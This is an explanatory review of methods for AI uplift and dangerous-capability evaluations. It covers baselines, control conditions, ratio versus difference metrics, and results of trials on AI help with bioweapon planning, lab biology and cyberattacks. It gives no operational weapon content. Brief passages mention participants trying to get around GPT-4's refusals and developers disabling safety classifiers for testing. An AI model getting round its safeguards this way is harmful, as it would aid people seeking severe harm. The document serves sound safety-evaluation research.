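# Choosing feasible baselines for uplift and dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

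## Uplift, control groups and baselines

An uplift evaluation tests whether access to an AI system changes what people can do. Developers, governments and independent researchers run these evaluations on many kinds of work, including programming, medicine and law. The ones that matter most in AI policy concern severe harm, such as whether a language model would help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These are a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Some dangerous-capability evaluations need no human participants because the model does the task alone. An uplift evaluation needs participants and a comparison with how people would do without the model. If 60% of participants complete a task with the model's help, that figure alone is weak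 evidence of how much the model helped, because 55% might have completed the task anyway.

Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do, relative to a stated comparison, but not everyone uses the word this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) links it to helping bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human involved. The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes improvement. This is a reasonable concern, since uplift can be zero or negative, and some trials have found that AI access did not raise performance.

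Measuring uplift requires an estimate of how the same people would have done on the same task without the model. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, because a person who has just done the task with the model can't then do it fresh without it. The standard substitute is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give one group the model, and compare the groups' average results. Random assignment makes reasonably large groups similar in skill, motivation and everything else that matters, so researchers can attribute a difference to the model if it is too large to be due to chance. This only works if the groups differ only in AI access. If the AI group also gets a better interface or an extra hour of training, the trial measures the combined effect.

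### Control conditions and baselines

People often call whatever the AI group is compared with "the baseline". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, and distinguished two terms. A *control condition* is the comparison group inside a study, which researchers use to identify the effect of AI access. A *baseline* is the reference point for judging the size of that effect, often across several studies or years.

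A trial's control group can also be the baseline, but it doesn't have to be. If the control group can use the web but not AI, the trial estimates how much the model added for those participants that month. An official reading the result may instead want to know how people with the model compare with people who had the tools of 2023, people with last year's model, or a trained specialist. Each of these comparison points is a baseline, but the trial may not include any of them.

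(There is a third usage, in which "baseline" means a participant's score before the experiment starts. It is common in other fields, and it causes trouble here, because people improve with practice. A "before" score does not replace a control group.)

Distinguishing control groups from baselines helps because they go wrong in different ways. If members of the control group use a chatbot without telling the researchers, which is called contamination, the estimate of the effect is inaccurate. An outdated baseline misleads readers about the estimate's importance without changing the estimate itself. Paskov and colleagues therefore classify contamination as a problem of internal validity (whether the study identified a causal effect) and outdated baselines as a problem of external validity (whether the result holds for other people, times and settings).

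Control groups also always have some tools or help other than the model, and these need to be described as carefully as the model is. One of the practitioners gave the example of programmers, who already had autocomplete and other coding software before the AI assistant Copilot arrived. In the studies that the practitioners described, control groups had help ranging from basic web search to human experts.

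### One model, three uplifts

A short formula makes the dependence plain. Write *c* for the comparison condition. Then

$$U(c) = E[Y(\text{AI})] - E[Y(c)]$$

where *Y*(AI) is how a person does with the model, *Y*(*c*) is how that person does under condition *c*, and *E* is the average over the population of interest. If the outcome is success or failure, the averages are success rates.

In an invented example, people with a new model succeed at some task 60% of the time. Evaluators have three candidates for *c*, all of them success rates for the same kind of people on the same task.

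| Comparison condition *c* | Success under *c* | Difference | Ratio | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted internet, no AI | 20% | 40 points | 3 | What does the model add for someone with no AI at all? |
| Today's AI-assisted search | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 | What does it add to the search tools people use now? |
| The previous model | 55% | 5 points | 1.09 | What does the upgrade add? |

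None of the three uplifts is the true one. They are correct answers to different questions, and it is easy to see exactly where they part. Subtract one uplift from another and the term for the new model cancels:

$$U(c_1) - U(c_2) = E[Y(c_2)] - E[Y(c_1)]$$

So two teams that report uplifts of 40 points and 5 points may agree on everything about the new model. The 35-point difference comes from their baselines, since one team compares the new model with a restricted internet and the other compares it with the previous model. Of the 40 points, 20 come from moving from restricted internet to AI-assisted search, 15 from moving from there to the previous model, and 5 from moving to the new one.

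Other parts of the formula also need to be specified. The average depends on the population, and will usually differ between novices and experts. "With the model" can mean that researchers offered access or that participants used it, and the two give quite different quantities if many participants ignore the offer. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for reporting results, with slots for the population and task, the kind of access, the estimated change with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what the study supports.

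### Differences and ratios

The table gives each uplift as both a difference and a ratio, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for the ratio, which divides performance with AI by performance without it. In this comparison, people without AI keep the search engines and other tools they normally have. A ratio has no units, so readers can compare uplift between a study that counts correct answers and one that counts items finished per minute. Anthropic has used ratios in its uplift studies.

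Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that increases in risk should be expressed in absolute terms, and their reason is hard to dispute. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. Similarly, a model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% and one that raises it from 20% to 60% both triple it, but among a hundred people who try, the first produces two more successes and the second produces forty.

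Ratios of success rates also have a ceiling. Because no group can succeed more than 100% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 5 when the comparison group succeeds 20% of the time, 2.5 at 40%, or about 1.8 at 55%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect worth worrying about, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. In the invented case, even a perfect model would just reach that ratio against a restricted internet, and could never reach it against AI-assisted search. The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Going from 20% to 60% success triples the successes but only halves the failures, while the difference is 40 points either way. Ratios are even more of a problem for scores on a subjective scale, because the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a doubling, but if the scale is relabelled 0 to 4, the same rise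 is from 1 to 3, a tripling.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio divides by zero and is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this useful because it flags that the model has made the impossible possible and deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That qualitative point is sound, but zero successes in a small sample don't establish that the true rate is zero. If none of 20 participants succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With a 14% baseline, a 60% success rate with the model would give a ratio of a little over 4.

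For most safety purposes, the difference between the two success rates is a better headline figure than their ratio, because multiplying the difference by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. The ratio is useful when outcomes are measured in different units and have a true zero, as time and counts do. It is also useful for describing how much a model multiplies a known rate. Publishing both success rates is best, because readers can then calculate the difference and the ratio.

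### From uplift to risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Absolute risk* is the total amount. *Marginal risk* is the part that a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. (The vocabulary has a trap in it: to state marginal risk "in absolute terms", as Koessler and colleagues recommend, means to give it in percentage points or lives instead of as a percentage change. It is still marginal risk.)

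Suppose, generously, that ten people a year attempt some harmful task, that the model does not affect how many try, and that the success rates from the example apply to them. If all ten use the new model, six succeed. This absolute figure is the same for every baseline. The marginal figure is four a year against a restricted internet, two against AI-assisted search and 0.5 against the previous model.

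Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so estimates of total risk rest on little evidence, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A comparison can be informative even when the total is unknown. Uplift is only part of marginal risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how capable they already are, and how well prepared society is to stop them.

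### Why safety decisions turn on the comparison

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks built around *capability thresholds*, levels of capability at which the company commits to extra safeguards before it goes ahead. Many of these thresholds involve a comparison, but often don't specify exactly what the model should be compared with. Amazon's framework, for example, refers to material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might include other companies' models. Amazon researchers and the consultancy Nemesys Insights used a narrower comparison when they put the idea into practice in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They gave participants without the model a traditional search engine.

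If a rule required extra safeguards whenever uplift exceeded 10 percentage points, the choice of baseline alone would determine whether the model in the example needed them. It would need them if uplift were measured against a restricted internet or AI-assisted search, but not if it were measured against the previous model.

One argument for the tougher comparison is that an openly released model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument and criticizes most evaluations for still lacking a systematic comparison of this kind. Koessler and colleagues, however, think it is unclear whether the reference should include current AI systems at all and, if so, whether a company's own earlier models count. They also worry about counting models that competitors are expected to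 release, since each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless.

The baseline should fit the decision that the result will inform. An executive deciding whether to release one more model, when the previous one will stay available either way, needs something close to the 5-point figure. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on defenses against AI-assisted attacks needs to know how much more people can do than before they had AI, and the 40-point figure is closer to that. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed similarly advised stating both the control condition and the baseline, and matching them to the decision.

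Evaluators should also choose the baseline before they see results. Otherwise, they could pick a comparison that produces the conclusion they want. Gupta and colleagues propose specifying in advance the population, the information available to people without the model, the scoring and the rule for calling an effect material. Current practice falls short of this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* shows that developers' safety policies do not even specify consistently whether the comparison is a world without modern AI or one that includes existing models.

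### What makes a baseline feasible

A comparison can fit a decision perfectly and still be one that nobody could make. Call a baseline *feasible* if it passes two tests:

1. Could the relevant people actually be in this condition?
2. Can the evaluator create the condition, or use a record of it?

"The relevant people" are those whose behavior the decision is about, and they are often not the people in the study. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they study students or professionals instead. The first test is still about the options available to the terrorist.

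AI-assisted search easily passes both tests, provided the evaluator notes which version participants had. The previous model passes as long as people can still get it and the evaluator can still run it. The restricted internet can pass the second test, because an evaluator can block AI sites in a laboratory, at least roughly. The first test is harder to pass, because a person planning harm today can easily use chatbots, and it is not obvious who the restricted condition describes.

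Having only the tools of 2023 is not a real condition for anyone acting now, so it fails the first test. It was real for people in 2023, though, and if someone tested comparable participants on the same task that year, the record gives a feasible baseline for measuring how much has changed since. Other conditions fail only the second test. A hostile group may have its own specialists and private notes, so its situation is real, but an outsider can neither reproduce it nor look it up.

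Some baselines can neither be run with a real control group nor found in existing records. One example is today's participants, with today's habits and today's web, but without anything AI has contributed to either. An analyst can still estimate how such people would do, but the estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. Ecologists face the same difficulty with null models, which are randomized versions of real data meant to show what nature would look like without some process.

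Feasibility alone does not determine which baseline to use. In the example, the previous model passes both tests, but comparing the new model with it makes the new model look least dangerous.

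## Control groups in human uplift trials

Most uplift trials use a similar control group, whose members may search the web but may not use AI models. This is usually called an *internet-only control*. The standard reason for it, as given by Anthropic, is that a test of how useful AI is should compare it with the most easily accessible alternative, which Anthropic takes to be the internet.

Trials have used "internet-only" to describe quite different conditions. In one trial, the control group could read web forums but could not post on them or send email. In another, experts stepped in when people got stuck. The trials also differ in who took part, how long they had and what counted as success, so the headline numbers mean little unless the reader knows how each trial was designed.

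### Plans on paper

The earliest controlled trials had people write plans, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In a RAND exercise that Gupta and colleagues summarize, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the web alone and others with the web and a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), since chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

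OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) later reported a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, a random half could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours, under supervision, to answer five research questions about different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had GPT-4.

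GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. People with GPT-4 were no faster, and they found the questions about as hard as the control group did.

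The two groups used different models, so the experts' larger gain may not be due to their expertise. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Web access alone was also a stronger baseline than OpenAI had expected, because a quick search turned up step-by-step methods. GPT-4 could not browse the web or run analysis tools in this trial, so the result is mainly of historical interest now.

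In 2025, Anthropic reported much larger gains from a planning trial in the system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards, including its extended reasoning and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times.

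Before looking at what those ratios led to, it helps to know where Anthropic had drawn its lines. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The upper line was out of reach. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. (Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, since only 75 points were left.)

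Whether Opus 4 crossed the lower line depended heavily on a handful of people in the control group. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.86, which is over the line. Chance could easily move the average of eight to ten people by three points, and the margin on their results was 13 points either way. So Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a clear pass. It judged Opus 4 too close to the line to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, but concluded that Sonnet 4 fell short. It also reported that every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude.

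In Amazon's far larger trial, Gupta and colleagues gave 527 non-experts chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. For each domain, one group spent a six-hour day writing an attack plan with a traditional search engine, and a second group spent the same amount of time writing one with a pre-release model. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then had four hours on a second day to improve it with the model. Each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings from experts who did not know whether the writer had used the model.

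The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved a score significantly and by at least 10% of its scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Of the four domains, only the radiological one met this test. In the biological domain, the trial therefore found no material uplift, whereas Anthropic's much smaller trial had found a large one, though the two used different models and scoring. Amazon later trained the model further against the radiological uses and updated its content filters, and the model then no longer met the criteria for material uplift.

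Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so the trial had no control group for revised plans. The researchers compared each second-day plan with the same person's first-day plan, but four more hours and a second look might improve a plan even without the model. The overall verdict is less vulnerable to this problem because it also required plans written from scratch with the model to beat the control group's. There was no such check on the separate finding that the model helped people improve the operational side of their chemical plans.

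Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with no internet-only group. Twenty novices planned a hazardous biological task on paper, ten using the company's new model, Beam, and ten using Kimi K3, a competing Chinese model. The difference between the groups was not significant, and one extreme score had a large effect on the averages. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Comparing two models can't establish that, because both might help equally. The conclusion has to rest on how low the scores were in both groups, because if people with AI produce almost nothing of value, the AI can't have added much.

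### Work in the laboratory

A written plan leaves out the skills in biology that people learn by doing it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial of those skills. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology. Their task was to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common and harmless procedure that takes about three days. Five people had access to the internet. The other five also had OpenAI's o1 model and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode.

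On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. Those who failed could try once more, which brought the AI group's total to four. Romero-Severson and colleagues give a total of three for the control group, but the successes they list add up to two.

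Experts in this pilot offered help to people in either group who got stuck, and gave brief guidance before second attempts. The control group therefore had the internet plus occasional expert help. This was sensible for a pilot, since the researchers wanted to observe every stage of the work and couldn't observe the later stages if people gave up early. But the help raised the control group's success by an unknown amount, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating that group's results as a true measure of the task's difficulty.

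Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 and gave participants no technical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 novices who took part, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All of them had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to an internet-only group (76 people) or an AI group (77 people). They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

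The AI group could use the web and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which methods to use and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI access made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

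This result isn't evidence of uplift, but it isn't strong evidence against uplift either, because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The results on individual tasks look better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks (the three core ones, plus basic pipetting and measuring RNA), though none of the differences was significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet-only group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This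 last comparison is a little less reliable because attendance came after randomization, so the people who kept coming may differ between the groups.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly, a task for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave people modest help in starting tasks and getting further through them, but it had no visible effect on how many finished.

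Few people had expected this result. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. In a post for METR, which evaluates AI models, one of the researchers says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher adds that the trial cost $1.9 million and argues that the control group's result is valuable in itself, because experts had disagreed about how well novices do without AI.

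Both groups in this trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Demonstration videos may be the strongest alternative to a chatbot for learning to handle cells, and both groups had access to them.

### Tasks at a computer

The largest gains come from questions and problems that people solve on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

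Ten of the participants had backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy. They worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience. Most of them did one long task each, either with AI or without.

The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That number is a ratio of *odds*, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and it is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. Starting from the control group's accuracy of about 5%, the calculation is

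$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 0.18$$

so accuracy with AI should be about 18%. Zhang and colleagues give it as a little over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose by about three and a half times, or 12 percentage points. That is still a large effect, and on some tests it was larger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions about work with viruses, the average score rose from 5% to 28%, which is above the 22% that expert virologists scored. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

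The best model working alone scored higher than novices using models on most of the tests where the researchers compared them. The trial therefore measured what the novices achieved with the models, which was often less than the models could do.

A trial on hacking had results more like Active Site's. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that RAND ran for the British government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were top specialists. Half had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and half had no AI. Both groups worked through three simulated attacks from beginning to end.

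Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most estimates of uplift in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. The models refused some requests from half of the participants with access to them, so the trial measured uplift from models with working safeguards. Anthropic and Active Site had switched off at least some safeguards in their trials.

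### What "internet-only" allowed

According to Vaccaro and colleagues, existing uplift studies cannot be meaningfully compared because of small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. The rules for control groups are among the methods that differ between studies.

| Trial | What the control group could use | How the researchers kept AI out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The web, search engines, databases and prior knowledge | Disqualification for using any generative AI, including AI search; proctors watched the biologists' screens |
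| Anthropic | "Basic internet resources" | No detail |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Papers, suppliers' protocols, blogs and other non-AI web sources, plus expert help when stuck | Observers in the laboratory |
| Hong and colleagues | Search engines, videos, databases, courses and textbooks; forums and social media to read only | Blocks on devices and on the network, including AI summaries in search results |
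| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary web search and other sources | A rule against AI; use of Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries; logs of the study's own AI platform |
| Aguirre and colleagues | No detail in the published summary | No AI access |
| Gupta and colleagues | The web, through a traditional search engine | No access to the model |

Researchers have dealt differently with AI inside search engines. OpenAI banned it as early as 2023 or 2024, when Google's version was still experimental. Active Site blocked it with firewalls. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to avoid it by clicking on the right tab. They acknowledge that people might have used AI outside the study's platform, though most of those doing the written tasks were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat. In Anthropic's trial, "basic internet resources" could mean search results with or without AI summaries.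 If some people in a control group use AI, the trial will usually understate the uplift.

The trials differed even more in the human help they allowed. A real novice with no AI could post a question on a forum, email a researcher or ask a friend. Active Site blocked all of this for both groups because it wanted to study someone working without outside assistance, whereas Los Alamos supplied experts. Which rule is better depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. Active Site's rule suits a loner who fears exposure better than a group with contacts. The choice probably affects the result, because a chatbot can stand in for a knowledgeable friend and so should add more for people who don't have one.

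The materials researchers give the control group matter as much as those they withhold. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a difficult virology design problem, both groups received the published paper that described the underlying method. This was the only one of the eight task sets where AI didn't help. Participants without it scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. The researchers suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper instead of searching for the method. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. But it suggests that much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding the right source, and that giving the control group a better starting point would reduce the measured uplift.

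What an uplift trial measures also depends on which other tools the AI group had. In the OpenAI, Anthropic, Los Alamos and Active Site trials, the AI group had the model plus the same web access as the control group, so the difference between the groups is what the model added. Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had a search engine "instead". If people with the model could not also search the web, that trial measured the gain from replacing a search engine with the model, which is usually smaller than the gain from adding the model to a search engine.

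### Why results on paper and in the laboratory differ

AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' questions and raised plan scores from 25% to 63% in Anthropic's trial, but Active Site found no gain in completed laboratory work. All three studies had internet-only control groups with different rules, so the control groups might explain the difference in results.

Differences between the control groups probably don't explain the gap between the two trials' results. Active Site enforced its ban on AI strictly and cut its participants off from human advice, both of which should make AI look *more* useful. Only 4 of the 76 people in its control group reported using AI for help with the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues enforced their ban more loosely, which should make AI look less useful. Applying the same rules in both trials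 would therefore, if anything, have widened the gap. Time is the one difference that might help explain it, because people with 156 hours and all of YouTube can make up for a lack of AI in ways that people with an afternoon can't.

Active Site's own data offer a better clue because they include several outcomes for the same control group. The 76 people in that group did slightly better than the AI group on the full sequence, but clearly worse at growing cells and worse on 21 of 22 steps. A measure that gives credit for partial progress can show a gain that an all-or-nothing measure misses, especially when very few people complete the sequence.

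Conversely, the rubric in Anthropic's trial gave credit for each part of a plan, and people with Opus 4 scored far higher than those without it. But everyone made critical errors. If the graders had asked only whether a plan would work as written, both groups might well have scored close to zero, and the trial, like others, would have found no uplift.

The trials also differ in their tasks, which is the most popular explanation of the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the Active Site trial with Zhang and colleagues' and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This explanation has some merit. A model can identify correct answers but can't do the lab work, and a novice may not notice that its advice is wrong until the cells have died. In the Active Site trial, participants with access to the models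 lost faith in them over the weeks, while the control group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

But the distinction between digital and physical tasks does not separate the results very well. RAND's entirely digital hacking trial found mostly insignificant uplift for complete attacks, and OpenAI's and Amazon's digital trials of biological planning found small or immaterial gains. In both RAND's trial and Active Site's, people had to complete a long sequence of steps in which one failure could ruin the whole attempt, and AI helped most visibly with getting started. The number of steps may matter at least as much as whether the work takes place in a laboratory.

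Differences between models explain only some of the contrasts. GPT-4 in early 2024 was much weaker than Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which could easily account for OpenAI's small gains next to Anthropic's large ones. But model differences do little to explain why Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Active Site did not, since participants in both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Opus 4, but that makes the contrast slightly harder to explain, because their large gains came mostly from the other models.

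The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested language models or written prompts for them. Active Site's participants took a four-hour course, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to look at, an obvious thing to try when an experiment goes wrong. The researcher writing for METR points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may understate what people could do after more practice or with better tools built on the model. Hong and colleagues looked for evidence of this but found that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. That result is inconclusive, because the heavy users may have been those who were struggling.

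To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary one thing at a time. The same novices could write a laboratory protocol and then carry it out, with the same internet rules and AI models for both tasks. Graders could score each task for partial progress and for complete success. If AI improved the protocols but not the laboratory work, that would be good evidence that physical skill is the obstacle. If AI improved partial scores on both tasks but complete success on neither, the contrast between written and laboratory results would be mostly due to scoring.

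## When a no-AI condition cannot be met

Most of these trials depend on a control group that works without AI, and such a group is getting harder to create. About half of adults in the United States use chatbots, and 24% use them every day, according to Pew Research Center. Search engines show unrequested AI answers, people in control groups can secretly use a chatbot, and some people refuse to join a study that might make them work without AI. These problems usually make uplift look smaller than it is. Researchers can prevent some of them with strict rules, but the rules may put the control group in conditions that nobody outside the study faces, which can distort the estimate in either direction.

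### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners and held 16 interviews in July and August 2025, each lasting 30 to 70 minutes. They found the first candidates through published studies and asked interviewees to suggest others. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants. The teams behind three of the studies did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews include experience that published papers leave out.

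Two researchers independently coded each transcript for recurring themes, and the team sorted the themes into nine challenges and nine solutions. The team also rated how specific each challenge is to language models. Choosing a control condition and keeping AI out of it both got the middle rating, meaning that researchers in other fields have met the same problem but their usual solutions are inadequate here. One practitioner said that people in a drug trial who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas anyone can get access to a chatbot.

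Several practitioners also described a trade-off between realism and control. Long studies in natural settings look more like real AI use, but they give participants more chances to use AI against the rules or to pick up ideas from someone with access to it. Short, tightly supervised studies avoid this problem but provide less evidence about ordinary life.

The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur but weak evidence of how often they occur. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and 14 of the 16 worked at American institutions. Two members of the research team had also worked on Active Site's laboratory trial, so interviewers and interviewees came from the same small field.

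### AI in search results and web pages

A control group can get help from AI without opening a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly include AI and that people use AI to write a growing amount of online content (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025).

If ordinary searching gives people a fraction *f* of the model's benefit, the measured uplift is (1 − *f*) times the uplift over no AI. In the invented example from the first section, a trial whose control group sees AI summaries would measure an uplift of 20 points. This result is wrong only if the researchers present it as the uplift over no AI, which is 40 points.

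AI-written web pages are harder to deal with than AI summaries. Accurate pages help the control group, which shrinks the measured uplift. Inaccurate pages waste everyone's time, but they may do more harm to the control group, which has no chatbot to check them against, and this would increase the measured uplift. Researchers can't reliably block AI-written pages because they look like any others. Active Site and Zhang and colleagues took measures against AI summaries, but these could not remove AI-written text from ordinary websites.

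Evaluators could at least estimate the control group's exposure to AI-generated text. Pew has run an AI-detection tool on a large sample of web pages from the past five years, and a research team could do the same with the pages in the group's browsing history.

### Secret use

Suppose that a share *q* of the control group secretly uses AI and gains its full benefit. Write *p*₁ for the success rate with AI and *p*₀ for the rate without it. The measured uplift is then

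$$p_1 - \left[(1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1\right] = (1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

A true uplift of 40 points is measured as 30 if a quarter of the control group cheats by using AI. If the true rates are 60% with AI and 20% without it, cheating raises the control group's rate to 30% and turns a tripling into a doubling. Detecting 30 points as reliably as 40 also takes about 1.8 times as many participants, because the necessary sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect.

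People in the AI group can also dilute the effect by ignoring the AI. If a share *a* of them use it, the measured uplift is (*a* − *q*) times the effect of use. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tried to measure both shares. In late 2025 they had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a business problem from a short report and answer an email about it. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot built into the page. Participants had a considerable incentive to cheat, since the best performers earned vouchers worth more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage for about 20 minutes of work.

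The software saved people's answers every minute and recorded when they left the page. In the control group, 31% left at least once. The researchers found direct traces of a chatbot, such as emojis or pasted bits of conversation, in the answers of 6% of the group. Another 7% had left the page and then added text in a burst, much as people using the built-in assistant did. The estimate of secret use is therefore 13%, while 84% of the AI group used the assistant, so being offered the assistant raised AI use by only 71 percentage points.

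This makes the reported gains conservative. Among people with less education, access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary). Dividing that by the 70-percentage-point difference in AI use between those with and without access gives about 1.8 standard deviations for AI use itself. The calculation assumes that the offer affected scores only through AI use, and that secret users gained as much as open ones. More of the adjustment comes from people who had access but ignored the assistant (19%) than from people who cheated by using AI when they weren't allowed to (11%).

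The 13% is uncertain. Someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it out gradually would not have been detected, while some people whose text appeared in sudden bursts may have written it themselves elsewhere. The difference in AI use would be 78 points if only the direct traces were counted, and 53 points if everyone who left the page were counted.
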